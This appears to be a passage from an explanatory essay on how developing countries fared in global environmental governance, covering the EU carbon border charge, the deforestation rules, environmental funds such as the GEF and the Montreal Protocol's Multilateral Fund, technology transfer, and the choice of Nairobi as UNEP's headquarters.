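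The ruling also cited Principle 12 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which developing countries have invoked ever since. Under it, environmental trade measures should not be arbitrary or a disguised form of protection, and governments should avoid acting alone on environmental problems outside their own territory and base measures on international consensus "as far as possible". The principle is not binding, and "as far as possible" leaves room for a government to act alone if it loses patience with negotiations. The principle also complicates the case against a stronger environmental body, because governments need somewhere to reach the consensus that would replace unilateral barriers.

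### The word "unwarranted"

Fears about aid and trade came up again before Rio+20, but they centered more on the "green economy", one of the summit's two main themes, than on UNEP. At a regional meeting in Seoul in October 2011, some Asian and Pacific governments warned that the idea should not lead to protectionism or conditionalities. African governments made a similar point in Addis Ababa that month, while agreeing that UNEP should be stronger. They evidently did not think a stronger UNEP had to bring trade barriers.

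In the negotiations, the G77 wanted the final document to set out what a green economy should not do. By May 2012 the draft listed things to avoid, including trade barriers and conditions on aid and other finance. The EU, the United States and Japan insisted on inserting "unwarranted" before "conditionalities", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–22 June 2012* (2012), and the word stayed in the final text.

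The insertion changed the meaning considerably. The G77's version would have rejected all conditions on aid, at least as a political commitment. The final version accepts that some conditions are warranted but does not specify which ones or who decides, and in practice the donor does. Donors had a reasonable argument, since few parliaments will approve aid without some say over how the recipient government spends it. On trade, the document repeated much of Principle 12. Raman's *Final text of outcome document adopted* reports that China complained afterwards that the text only partly reflected its concerns about trade measures.

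Lenders have imposed environmental conditions without a new organization. In 1985 the World Bank suspended payments for a road and settlement project in the Brazilian Amazon because of the damage to forests and indigenous people. Since 2022 the IMF has offered long-term loans for resilience and sustainability, and it releases the money as borrowers complete agreed reforms, many of them on climate. An environmental agency with one vote for each country might have given lenders more standards to cite, but borrowers might also have used its standards to resist excessive demands.

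### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU has since introduced the kind of trade measure that developing countries feared, even though no World Environment Organization was created. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a charge on the greenhouse gases released in making certain imported goods. European factories need allowances for their emissions, and the EU worried that production would move to countries where emitting costs nothing. The charge has applied since 1 January 2026 to aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilizers, hydrogen, and iron and steel (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026).

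The European importer, not the foreign factory, must surrender one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) or its equivalent. No importer has paid yet because certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027, and importers have until 30 September 2027 to settle their bill for 2026 (Silva, 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). But the charge already affects contracts, because buyers know what they will owe and can ask for a lower price or choose another supplier.

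For example, if an importer of hot-rolled steel coil from India has no verified emissions figures from the mill, it must use a default value set by the EU. According to GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?*, this value is 4.28 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, and the EU adds 10 percent in 2026, for a total of 4.708 tonnes.

The importer then subtracts an amount for the free allowances that European steelmakers still receive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets this deduction as a product benchmark multiplied by two factors. The benchmark for this coil is 1.370 tonnes. The first factor is 97.5 percent for 2026. The second, which corrects the total supply of free allowances, is assumed here to be 1. The deduction is therefore about 1.336 tonnes.

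A certificate's price follows the auction price of European allowances. For goods imported in the third quarter of 2026, it is €82.32, as Crane reported in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (2026). The table compares the default calculation with one for a hypothetical mill that can prove emissions of 2 tonnes and receives the same deduction.

| Per tonne of steel coil | Indian default value | Mill with verified emissions |
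|---|---|---|
| Emissions counted | 4.708 t | 2.000 t |
| Deduction for free allowances | 1.336 t | 1.336 t |
| Emissions charged | 3.372 t | 0.664 t |
| Charge at €82.32 per tonne of CO2 | About €278 | About €55 |

In *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, EUROMETAL, an association of European steel distributors, reported a lower first-quarter price of €75.36. At that price, the default charge would be about €254, and the charge for the mill with verified emissions would be about €50.

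The charge is large relative to the price of steel. In December 2025 an Italian buyer ordered a shipload of Indian coil at about €430 a tonne, according to EUROMETAL's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. On default values, the charge would have added about €270. It will rise as the addition to the default value increases to 30 percent in 2028 and as the EU phases out free allowances, which end in 2034. With no deduction and an unchanged carbon price, the default charge on Indian coil would reach about €458 a tonne, more than the coil cost in December 2025. The mill with verified emissions would face about €165.

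The burden thus depends largely on whether a producer can document its emissions, as well as on how much it emits. This gives a real basis to the fear that rich countries would set environmental standards and poor countries would struggle to prove they met them. A large Indian steelmaker can hire verifiers, but a small producer in a poorer country may find the cost hard to justify.

The EU's mistakes show another disadvantage of rules written by the importing side. Officials accidentally left some values for Zambia, Zimbabwe, Gabon, Liberia and other countries out of the EU's tables of default values, so importers had to use general values that were the same or higher. The EU corrected the tables retroactively in July 2026 (Europalov, *EUs karbongrensejusteringsmekanisme*, 2026), but the countries concerned had no vote on the tables.

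### Who loses from the charge?

The effects vary widely within the South. Traders expected Brazil to remain a "manageable" supplier of steel slab, while India and Indonesia received very high default values, according to EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*. Turkey is also heavily exposed, ranking second by tonnage among exporters of the covered goods to the EU (Oral, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, 2026).

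UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, estimated in 2021 that an EU charge of $44 per tonne of CO2 would reduce incomes in developing countries by $5.9 billion, raise them in developed countries by $2.5 billion, and cut global emissions by only about 0.1 percent. The estimates predate the EU's final decisions on the details, so they are a better guide to who would gain and lose than to the exact amounts. The losses are small for the South as a whole but could be serious for a country that sells much of its steel, aluminium or fertilizer to Europe.

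The EU defends its carbon border charge by arguing that it treats foreign and European producers alike. Importers pay the same carbon price, and under the Commission's regulation the combination of free allowances and the border charge should never favour European goods. A country can also keep the revenue by pricing carbon itself. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that importers may deduct carbon prices paid abroad, including those paid under Turkey's new trading system.

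Many developing countries object to equal treatment because they hold that rich countries owe more for climate change. The charge has no general exemption for the poorest countries. The option to keep the revenue is useful, but it also puts strong pressure on governments that did not want a carbon price, because they now have a financial reason to adopt one.

The European Commission has proposed extending the EU's carbon border charge to about 180 more products made from steel and aluminium, Silva reported in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (2026). Britain plans its own charge for 2027 and expects it to cost importers considerably less than the EU's, according to Silva's *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (2026). Exporters that sell to both markets will have to deal with two systems. Common methods for measuring emissions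 would reduce this work, and a global environmental body would be an obvious place to agree on them.

### The deforestation rules

The EU's deforestation regulation bars goods from the market instead of imposing a charge on them. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, along with many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they can show that the land they came from has not lost forest since the end of 2020, and they must supply the coordinates of the plots. The rule applies even if the clearing was legal in the producing country, so a Brazilian farmer can obey Brazil's forest law and still lose access to the European market.

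In 2023 the ambassadors of 17 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Ghana and Ivory Coast, protested that the regulation took the same approach to very different countries and would burden small farmers. The EU has postponed the rules twice, most recently in December 2025. They are now due to apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to the smallest from 30 June 2027. The delays give exporters more time, but protests from the South may not have been decisive, because companies in Europe had also complained about the paperwork.

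Forests are the clearest case in which the lack of a global agreement failed to protect developing countries. Many industrialized countries wanted a binding forest treaty at Rio in 1992. Malaysia, India and others resisted it as a threat to their control over their own resources, and governments adopted only a non-binding statement of principles. Three decades later the EU wrote its own forest standard. Forest countries might not have welcomed a treaty either, but they would have helped write it and could have asked for money in return.

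They can still go to the WTO, as Indonesia and Malaysia did over separate EU limits on biofuel made from palm oil. In 2024 and 2025 WTO panels accepted that the EU could restrict the fuel because of the risk of deforestation, but found fault with how it designed and applied some of the rules. The outcome was similar to that of the shrimp case. Trade judges could make the EU act more carefully, but they did not decide how to share the cost of protecting forests.

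### The dispute at the climate conferences

Developing countries have increasingly raised their objections at the UN climate talks. At the 2024 Baku conference, China, acting for itself, Brazil, India and South Africa, asked for an agenda item on "unilateral trade measures". The request contributed to a dispute that delayed the opening. The EU has argued that its carbon charge is a climate measure that complies with trade law, and that trade should be discussed at the WTO.

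At the next conference, in Belém in November 2025, governments repeated a line from the 1992 climate convention that measures against climate change, including unilateral ones, should not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. They also scheduled discussions on trade and climate for June 2026, 2027 and 2028, with the WTO and UNCTAD among the participants. The EU did not agree to change or suspend the charge.

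The WTO cannot easily settle disputes over the charge. Russia filed a complaint against it in May 2025, but the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved.

This history weakens the prediction that a new environmental body would bring trade barriers, since powerful importers introduced them without one. It also casts doubt on Esty's hope that common institutions would make such measures unnecessary, because the EU acted alone on climate change despite a treaty with nearly universal membership and annual conferences. Supporters of a stronger organization can reply that the climate conferences work by consensus and have no authority over trade disputes, so they were not the counterweight Esty had in mind. But an organization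 with the authority to stop the EU from imposing a carbon charge could also approve one, so developing countries would have had to decide whether its voting rules protected them.

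## What money and technology did developing countries ask for, and what did they get?

Governments accept environmental standards more easily when others help pay for them, and developing countries have asked for that help since before UNEP existed. The first money on offer was UNEP's Environment Fund. In February 1972 US president Richard Nixon proposed a voluntary fund of $100 million over five years, and the United States offered to contribute up to 40 percent if other countries provided the rest. The General Assembly set up the fund in the same resolution that created UNEP.

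Developing countries had several reasons to distrust the fund. The money might come out of donors' aid budgets, in which case it would pay for a pollution monitoring station instead of a school or a clinic. The fund would also compete with others, above all the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which relied on voluntary payments from much the same governments. Because payments to the fund were voluntary too, a large donor that disliked UNEP's plans could pay less, which would give donors influence beyond their votes.

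The fund's purposes added to the doubts, because it was mainly for monitoring, research, training and the exchange of information, while many poor countries wanted pipes, drains and housing. Developing countries got the Assembly to endorse in principle a separate fund for human settlements, but the resulting foundation opened in 1975 with only $4 million for four years.

The 1972 resolution promised "adequate measures" to provide additional money, so that environmental work would not harm poor countries' development priorities. It did not specify the amount or who would pay, and it left it to UNEP's executive director to keep the matter under review.

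The Environment Fund is still UNEP's most important source of flexible money. In *Review of management and administration in the United Nations Environment Programme*, UN inspector Conrod Hunte (2025) found that the fund had never reached its planned amount. Governments currently set that amount at $100 million a year, which is lower in real terms than the 1972 goal of $20 million a year, or roughly $150 million in today's prices.

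### Was the money additional?

Developing countries' main demand was what they called additionality, meaning that environmental money should be added to development aid, not taken from it. Rich countries accepted this in principle at Rio in 1992, but it is very hard to check whether the money they have given since then has been additional.

Suppose a government gives $1 billion in aid one year and $1.05 billion the next, including $100 million for a new environmental fund. The government can call the $100 million new, since it had never paid into such a fund before. A recipient can reply that all other aid has fallen from $1 billion to $950 million. Settling the argument would require knowing how much the government would have given without the fund.

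Accounting rules make the problem worse by letting donor governments count the same money toward both their environmental and aid promises. The *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* states that the GEF's purpose is to provide "new and additional" funding. But donors can count everything they pay into it as official development assistance, according to Climate Funds Update's *Global Environment Facility (GEF)*.

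A stricter test would count only money above the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Donors such as Norway and Denmark would pass, but most donors would have given no additional money. Aid from developed countries fell from about 0.33 percent of their national income in 1992 to 0.22 percent in 2001, a drop much larger than anything they paid into environmental funds. The end of the Cold War and tight budgets also explain the cuts, so the drop does not prove that environmental funding took money from development.

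### Who would have to pay?

An obvious remedy for unreliable donors is to replace voluntary payments with assessed contributions. This lets the organization plan ahead and hire permanent staff, and donors lose some of their power to reward or punish it. The drawback for developing countries is that they must also contribute.

How much each country would pay depends on the assessment scale. Under the UN's current scale, the smallest share is 0.001 percent, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01 percent. If UNEP used this scale to raise $100 million a year, the smallest payers would owe $1,000 each and no least developed country would owe more than $10,000. The United States would owe $22 million, China about $20 million, Brazil $1.4 million and India $1.1 million. Fixed contributions would be a minor expense for the poorest countries, which would probably spend more on sending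 a delegate to Nairobi. China had much more reason to worry, although its UN share was far smaller when the debate began.

Compulsory payments are not always reliable either. The UN has been short of cash because large members pay late or not at all. A country that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but in recent years this has happened mostly to poor or small countries.

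In 2001, Chee and Khor suggested a compromise in which all governments would pay assessed contributions for UNEP's administration, while developed countries would pay for its operations, whose costs would be larger and less predictable. This addressed the complaint that poor countries wanted a vote without paying. However, Chee and Khor did not specify how developed countries would divide the operational costs, what would happen if they refused to pay, or when a country that had grown rich should start paying as a developed one.

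In 2002 governments adopted a weaker measure, a voluntary indicative scale that suggests a payment for each country based on its UN share, its past contributions and economic indicators. The scale led many more countries to contribute, often in small amounts, and Hunte counted 94 contributors by the end of 2024. But the Environment Fund remains nearly as dependent on a few donors as before, and ten countries provided about three-quarters of its income that year.

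### How the ozone fund brought in India and China

Developing countries got their best deal in the ozone treaty. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and foams. Developing countries with low CFC use had ten extra years to comply, but the treaty contained no fund to help them. India and China stayed out. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators and could make CFCs themselves, so they could have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

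At a meeting in London in June 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which the United States had opposed only weeks earlier. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, and it would rise by up to $80 million if China and India joined. The two countries had made finance and technology a condition of joining. After getting a commitment to both, China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. They probably also joined because the Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it.

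Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund according to a scale based on the UN's scale of assessments. The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without the harmful chemical. If a refrigerator factory switches to another coolant, for example, the fund can pay for new equipment, training, patents and royalties. It does not pay for expansion unrelated to the switch.

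A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the projects. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. That means ten of the 14 votes, with at least four from each group. Each country's vote counts equally, regardless of how much it has paid.

The amended treaty also links poor countries' duties to rich countries' payments, which gives recipients more protection than most environmental agreements do. It acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on finance and technology. If a government cannot comply because the help is inadequate, it can notify the other parties, who must then decide what to do before they treat it as having broken the rules.

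Developing countries were due to stop making and using CFCs by 2010, and nearly all production did end. The one serious lapse came after 2012, when scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC and traced a large part of them to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery became public. China had received a great deal of money from the fund, so the funding did not guarantee compliance. But the treaty survived, and governments gave the fund a record $965 million for 2024–2026. Much of the fund's work now concerns the climate-warming gases that replaced CFCs.

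The record on technology was more mixed. Many companies received equipment and training, but owners of newer technology did not have to sell it cheaply. When an Indian company wanted to make the coolant HFC-134a, a foreign owner reportedly asked for about $25 million for the technology, several times what the Indian side thought it was worth. The alternatives were a joint venture under foreign control or limits on exports. The fund could pay a reasonable licence fee but could not force owners to accept one.

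Developing countries wanted other treaties to have their own funds, as the ozone agreement did. The United States had anticipated this, and the ozone agreement states that its fund sets no precedent for other environmental problems. Chee and Khor complained that the North had since rejected every proposal for a separate fund under an individual treaty. The North insisted on using the Global Environment Facility instead, but did not give the facility enough money for the work. Governments later softened this position on climate change and created the Green Climate Fund, whose board has equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries.

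### The Global Environment Facility

The GEF began in 1991 as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, which ran it with UNDP and UNEP on about $1 billion. Developing countries objected to the Bank's voting system, which gives more votes to countries that contribute more money. They had some bargaining power because the new climate and biodiversity treaties needed a financial mechanism, and they were reluctant to accept one controlled by donors. In March 1994, 73 governments agreed to make the GEF a separate institution, as described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Eighth GEF Assembly and 71st Meeting of the GEF Council* (2026). The World Bank still houses the GEF and manages its money.

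The GEF's Council has 32 seats, with 16 for developing countries, 14 for developed countries and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. This division remains in the GEF's rules of procedure (GEF 2024). Most seats represent a group of countries, and the Council normally decides by consensus. If it cannot agree, any member can ask for a formal vote.

A formal vote requires a double majority, meaning that the countries in favor must make up 60 percent of participating countries and have provided 60 percent of all contributions. A Council member who represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately.

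An imaginary proposal to give a larger share of grants to the poorest countries would need votes from at least 112 of the GEF's 186 members. The *GEF Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) puts total pledges at $24.9 billion in September 2025, of which about $1.2 billion had not yet arrived. That leaves $23.7 billion, so supporters must account for at least $14.2 billion. The real calculation also includes some payments from the pilot phase. The country groups and their contributions in the table are invented.

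| Countries in favour | Number of countries (112 needed) | Their contributions ($14.2 billion needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 developing countries | 140 | $0.7 billion | Fails |
| 36 developed countries | 36 | $22.5 billion | Fails |
| 140 developing and 20 developed countries | 160 | $13.7 billion | Fails |
| 100 developing and 20 developed countries | 120 | $15.5 billion | Passes |

Neither donors nor developing countries can pass a proposal alone, which is a large improvement for developing countries over the World Bank's system. But donors can block a proposal more easily. In the third case, 86 percent of the members are in favour, and the proposal fails because a few large donors oppose it. Developing countries can also block a proposal, but they need 75 votes, so Africa, Latin America and Asia would have to vote together, while half a dozen of the largest donors could be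 enough.

The two kinds of double majority also differ in how a country's growing wealth can affect its voting power. If China paid much more into the GEF, it would gain voting power, which it could use to support either donors or recipients. Paying more into the ozone fund would not give it more votes on that fund's committee.

### Criticisms of the GEF

Developing countries have less influence over the GEF than their seats on its Council suggest, because many important choices are made earlier. Every four years, contributing governments negotiate how much to provide and what the money should be for. The Council then approves the package, and the World Bank's board adopts it. To take part in the latest negotiations as a contributor, a government had to offer at least 4.5 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, according to the GEF trustee's *GEF-9 Replenishment* (2025).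 That was about $6.4 million. Climate Funds Update lists Brazil, China, India, Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa among the contributors to the previous round, but most poor countries could not reasonably spend this much to join negotiations over grants they hoped to receive.

The GEF also inherited the idea of incremental cost. If a coal plant costs $100 million and a wind farm with the same output costs $115 million, the GEF might pay the extra $15 million because lower emissions benefit the whole world. The country must find the first $100 million. This use of scarce money is defensible, but it works against the priorities developing countries set out before Stockholm. Dirty water and bad housing mainly harm people nearby, so they are a poor fit for a fund meant to produce global benefits. The GEF has since begun to cover land degradation, a major concern in Africa.

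Chee and Khor also complained that the treaties' instructions to the GEF, which it is supposed to follow, were often so general that it had considerable freedom to choose projects and even to shape policy. The treaty members are partly responsible for this, since they could have written clearer instructions. Chee and Khor nevertheless called the GEF's structure an important precedent because it combined the World Bank's voting by money with the UN's rule of one country, one vote.

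The World Bank has become much less dominant as a manager of projects. Its share of the GEF money approved for projects fell from 57 percent in the pilot phase to 8 percent in the round that began in 2022, while UNEP's share rose from 3 to 17 percent. Donors have also been fairly reliable in paying what they formally pledge, so the dispute is mainly about how much they are willing to pledge. Overdue payments were about $240 million in September 2025, or 1 percent of everything ever pledged.

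The GEF's latest funding round runs from July 2026 to June 2030. It opened with $3.9 billion in pledges, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that several Council members were disappointed. By October, new money from Spain and Uzbekistan had brought the total close to $4.4 billion, according to the GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. At the climate conference in November, the GEF announced that the total had passed $4.5 billion after pledges from Denmark and from South Korea, which offered the minimum for a contributor.

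Donors pledged about $4.7 billion in the previous round, so the cut in pledges is only a few percent before inflation. The usual figure for that round, $5.3 billion, makes the cut look larger because it is the GEF's planned budget, which also includes investment income and money left over from earlier rounds. After inflation, the cut in pledges is considerably larger than a few percent, since the GEF had to raise its minimum contribution by about an eighth between the two rounds to maintain its value.

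The GEF hopes to direct 35 percent of the new money to the least developed countries and small island states. It also wants to use a quarter of its resources to attract private investment. Some members warned that private money must not replace grants. Their concern is reasonable, because an investor can earn a return on a solar plant but rarely on protecting a swamp or disposing of old pesticides.

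### Technology on paper

The wording of the technology promises made at Rio gave rich countries several ways to avoid fulfilling them. Terms had to be "mutually agreed", and governments had to take account of intellectual property rights.

These promises were weak because private companies, not the governments making the promises, owned most of the technology. A declaration signed by their own government gave these companies no reason to offer a discount to a competitor in India or Brazil. Governments could have bought licences for developing countries, subsidized sales or attached sharing requirements to publicly funded research, but few did so on a large scale.

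Three years after Rio, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, moved policy in the other direction. It required members to offer patents in nearly all fields of technology for at least 20 years. Chee and Khor wrote that the promise made at Rio "essentially remains on paper", and they put part of the blame on these patent rules. They wanted an intergovernmental body to negotiate a general agreement on technology transfer. They also wanted developing countries to be able to test the technology they were offered, because companies had sometimes dumped obsolete or dangerous equipment there.

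The case against patents is strong for some products, such as the coolant the Indian company wanted, because a few companies controlled the best substitute. It is weaker for solar panels, because the basic patents had expired and many manufacturers competed. TRIPS also lets governments license a patent without the owner's consent under certain conditions, and the least developed countries do not have to apply most of the agreement until 2034. But a license is of little use to a country that lacks the engineers, suppliers and capital to make the product.

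At Rio+20 in 2012, developing countries asked again for a technology mechanism. Governments agreed only to have UN agencies identify options for one, and did not launch the Technology Facilitation Mechanism until 2015. It consists of a group of UN agencies, an annual forum and an online platform. It can help a government learn what technology exists and who might supply it, but it has no large fund for buying licences and no power over patent owners.

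At the Doha climate conference later in 2012, governments took a more practical step and chose a group led by UNEP to host the Climate Technology Centre. Developing countries can ask the centre for advice, for example on flood warnings or energy-saving standards. Much of its help is studies and expert assistance, so a country usually needs money from elsewhere to build anything.

Developing countries got some of the technology anyway, through commercial trade that the Rio negotiators had hardly planned. Chinese companies bought solar production equipment from Europe and the United States, learned to use it and expanded until panels became very cheap. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted cheaper and more reliable electricity. Cheap Chinese panels have probably done more to spread solar power than any UN mechanism. But importing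 panels does not necessarily give a country the ability to make them, and the least developed countries still mostly buy the technology from others.

### The argument over UNEP's money

UNEP has much more money than it used to, but not the kind developing countries wanted. Hunte found that its income for 2022 and 2023 was $1.35 billion, about 50 percent above its approved budget. Part of the difference may be due to accounting, because UNEP records a multi-year commitment as income in the year the donor confirms it.

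Only 16 percent of this income was core funding, which UNEP can use for its general work. UN members had agreed on a target of at least 30 percent core funding across the UN system. Contributions that donors had earmarked for specific activities made up 43 percent of UNEP's income. The GEF provided another 38 percent and the Green Climate Fund 3 percent, nearly all of it for particular projects.

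Earmarked money can still go to things poor countries want. Hunte attributes the growth of UNEP's projects to demand from governments as well as donors, and GEF projects need the recipient country's support. But earmarking makes it harder for UNEP to follow its own plan. In 2024, for example, UNEP began a trial that was to place 19 staff in UN country teams, but it cut the number to six for lack of funds and then put the trial on hold. To loosen donors' control, UNEP has set up broad funds for climate, nature and pollution. Only five countries paid into them in 2023 and 2024, and one of the five provided 55 percent of the money.

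At a meeting in Nairobi in September 2025, countries returned to their old dispute over who should fund UNEP, as Chatterjee (2025) describes in *Developed countries urged to lead funding of UNEP*. Kenya, speaking for the G77 and China, wanted developed countries to take the lead, especially by giving money that was not earmarked. Indonesia cited the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. The African Group more mildly encouraged all members to honour their contributions and increase them where possible.

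The EU wanted UNEP to look for more donors, including companies, foundations and development banks. Germany encouraged other countries that could afford it to pay into the Environment Fund, and Canada worried about relying on the top 15 contributors. Chile pointed out that companies were giving UNEP only $1.1 million, close to zero percent of its income. It added that money from the GEF and the Green Climate Fund ultimately came from the "same pockets" as governments' direct contributions.

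The same disagreement affected the GEF. In January 2026 Germany's development minister, Reem Alabali Radovan, urged traditional donors to maintain their support and asked emerging economies to take on more responsibility, according to the GEF (2026) summary of a meeting in Bonn. By June the GEF had a working group on its donor base and other subjects.

Both sides have a case. Rich countries promised to lead, and they cannot keep that promise by seeking money from companies that give almost nothing. But the labels "developed" and "developing" don't reliably show which countries can pay in 2026. In October and November 2025, India paid $4.7 million into the GEF, while Japan deposited promissory notes worth about $150 million. India can fairly cite its low income per person as a reason to pay less. China, South Korea and the wealthy Gulf states have a weaker argument for paying as little as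 poor countries, even if they owe less for past damage than Europe or the United States.

### When did rich countries agree?

Developing countries did best when donors needed their cooperation and could see what it would cost. The ozone treaty could have failed without India and China, the initial cost was a few hundred million dollars, and large chemical companies were ready to sell substitutes. So rich countries accepted regular payments, equal representation and a link between finance and compliance. Donors agreed to reform the Global Environment Facility (GEF) when they needed developing countries to accept a fund for the new climate and biodiversity treaties. The reform gave these countries a real veto but left donors free to decide how much to pay.

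A World Environment Organization gave developing countries much less leverage. Their refusal to join would not have threatened rich countries the way a billion refrigerators full of CFCs did. The proposed organization also had no budget that poor countries would lose by staying out. France and its allies could argue that a stronger agency would attract more money, but developing countries had reason to ask for the money first. The only fund that had largely met their demands had offered a specific amount before India and China joined.

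## Why does it matter that UNEP is in Nairobi?

Donors could reconsider their payments every year, but developing countries had already won the headquarters in Nairobi, and a reform could put it at risk. UNEP was the first UN body to have its world headquarters in a developing country. More than fifty years later, the only other one is UN-Habitat, the UN programme for cities and housing, according to *Infrastructure Investment and Expansion*, a page from UNON, the UN's administrative office in Nairobi. Many governments in the South therefore value the seat for reasons that have little to do with the environment. Critics think the location has weakened UNEP by keeping it far from the organizations it is supposed to coordinate. Delegates were already making both arguments in 1972.

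### How Kenya won

The Stockholm conference agreed to create an environment secretariat but left its location to the General Assembly. Thirteen countries, six Western and seven developing, offered to host it, according to *Inside the diplomatic moves that brought UNEP to Nairobi* (Osen, 2021), a newspaper account that draws on Johnson's history of UNEP. Nairobi's rivals included New York, Geneva, London, Vienna, Madrid, Monaco, Nicosia, Valletta, New Delhi, Mexico City and Cairo.

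Kenya had bid to host the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1966 and lost to Vienna. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that Kenya blamed the secret ballot. A government voting in secret can promise its support to one country and give it to another. In 1972 Kenya wanted an open vote, so that any developing country that sided with Geneva or New York would have to do so in public.

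Kenya's foreign minister, Njoroge Mungai, lobbied India and Brazil as well as African governments. He told them that the UN had no headquarters in Asia, Africa, South America or Eastern Europe and that it was time to put one in one of those regions. He later admitted that he meant Africa, but he could not easily say so to India and Brazil, which had no headquarters either.

On 3 November 1972 Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Joseph Odero-Jowi, introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and is open to every UN member. The draft asked governments to put the secretariat in a developing country but did not name Nairobi. This would rule out the Western cities before anyone had to choose between Nairobi and New Delhi. India, the last serious rival in the South, withdrew in Kenya's favour, and Mexico City and Cairo also dropped out.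 On 6 November Egypt, speaking for the G77, proposed adding the words "Nairobi, Kenya".

Opponents claimed that Nairobi was too remote and lacked hotels and a proper airport. Odero-Jowi's team answered overnight with a document in English and French listing the city's embassies, airlines and hotels. The team also reviewed the Assembly's rules and found that none required a secret ballot on locations. An earlier 17-page Kenyan press release had advertised a "crisp, pleasant and healthy climate", an airport that could handle jumbo jets, and resident missions from 55 countries.

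The United States demanded cost estimates for every site before a vote. According to the UN General Assembly record for 6 November, officials had prepared figures only for Geneva, where the secretariat was already working, and expected to need six to eight weeks to study the other cities. Odero-Jowi could not see why, since the officials had had the list of candidates since Stockholm. Britain backed the American request for a legal ruling and said it might propose replacing "Nairobi, Kenya" with London. The UN eventually estimated the cost at $2.3 million for Nairobi and $1.3 million for Geneva. The $1 million difference was about 5 percent of what governments hoped the Environment Fund would raise in a year.

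The committee chose Nairobi by 93 votes to 1, with 30 abstentions. Histories of UNEP often give this as the result, but the final decision came in the full Assembly on 15 December. The UN General Assembly's *Location of the environment secretariat* (1972), a voting record, shows 128 votes in favour, none against and no abstentions, with four countries not voting. The UN kept no list of how each country voted, but at least 27 of the 31 governments that had opposed Nairobi or abstained in the committee must have voted for it in December. These governments had probably not changed their minds, but they had lost, and opposing it again would only have annoyed the majority.

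### Fairness against efficiency

In its resolution, the UN General Assembly justified the choice of Nairobi entirely on grounds of fairness. It noted that the UN and all its specialized agencies had their headquarters in North America and Western Europe, and called for a more equitable distribution. The UN had regional commissions in Addis Ababa, Bangkok and Santiago, but no global body was headquartered in those cities.

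According to the UN General Assembly (1972) summary of the debate on 3 November, Odero-Jowi complained that the great powers monopolized important decisions and that developing countries had too small a part in the UN's work. He said governments had always chosen sites for political reasons, and developing countries wanted them to do so again. He was particularly scathing about the argument over facilities. When UNIDO was looking for a home, rich countries had told developing countries that they lacked suitable buildings and services, and that the UN could not pay to create them. On that reasoning no poor country could ever host a UN body, so he thought the UN was responsible for creating the facilities.

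Liberia's delegate added that developing countries needed "some sense of belonging" in the UN. He also expected a headquarters in Kenya to bring economic benefits to developing countries, particularly in Africa.

Bernard Zagorin, speaking for the United States, argued that the secretariat was mainly a coordinating unit and should therefore be at the centre of the UN system. His government preferred New York but would also consider Geneva, which Norway had suggested at Stockholm and in the General Assembly debate in October. Zagorin warned that governments would have to justify UNEP's performance to the legislatures that paid for it, and that bloc voting would make it harder for some countries to accept their commitments. Odero-Jowi replied, in Osen's account, that confrontations were "unavoidable when efforts are made to frustrate the will of the majority".

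Some developing countries also had doubts. Malta feared that the draft would formally divide the UN into two camps, and asked for "wider" instead of "equitable" distribution. Tunisia's delegate thought that stronger regional offices might help poor countries more than a headquarters in one of them. He wanted to wait a year for a full comparison of the sites, but said he would vote with the G77 if there was no consensus. His speech suggests that Kenya was right to want an open vote, since Tunisia might have voted differently in a secret one.

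The American argument about coordination was serious, because coordination was the main thing governments wanted from UNEP. But the existing UN bodies were all in the same few cities, so the argument would have applied equally to almost any new one, and a government that always accepted it would never have put a headquarters in the South.

### Why did governments choose Nairobi?

Scholars explain the decision differently. Adil Najam, who opposed a new environmental organization, saw the seat as part of what the South received for consenting to a global environmental body. The South's distrust was real, as the preparations for Stockholm had shown, but the order of events does not fit a direct bargain. The committee voted to create UNEP on 2 November, the day before Odero-Jowi introduced his draft, so developing countries had consented before they knew where the secretariat would be. They could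 still have withdrawn their consent in the final vote, but in the debate on 6 November only the United States hinted that support might weaken. Najam's explanation works better for the following decades, when the seat gave African governments in particular a reason to defend UNEP.

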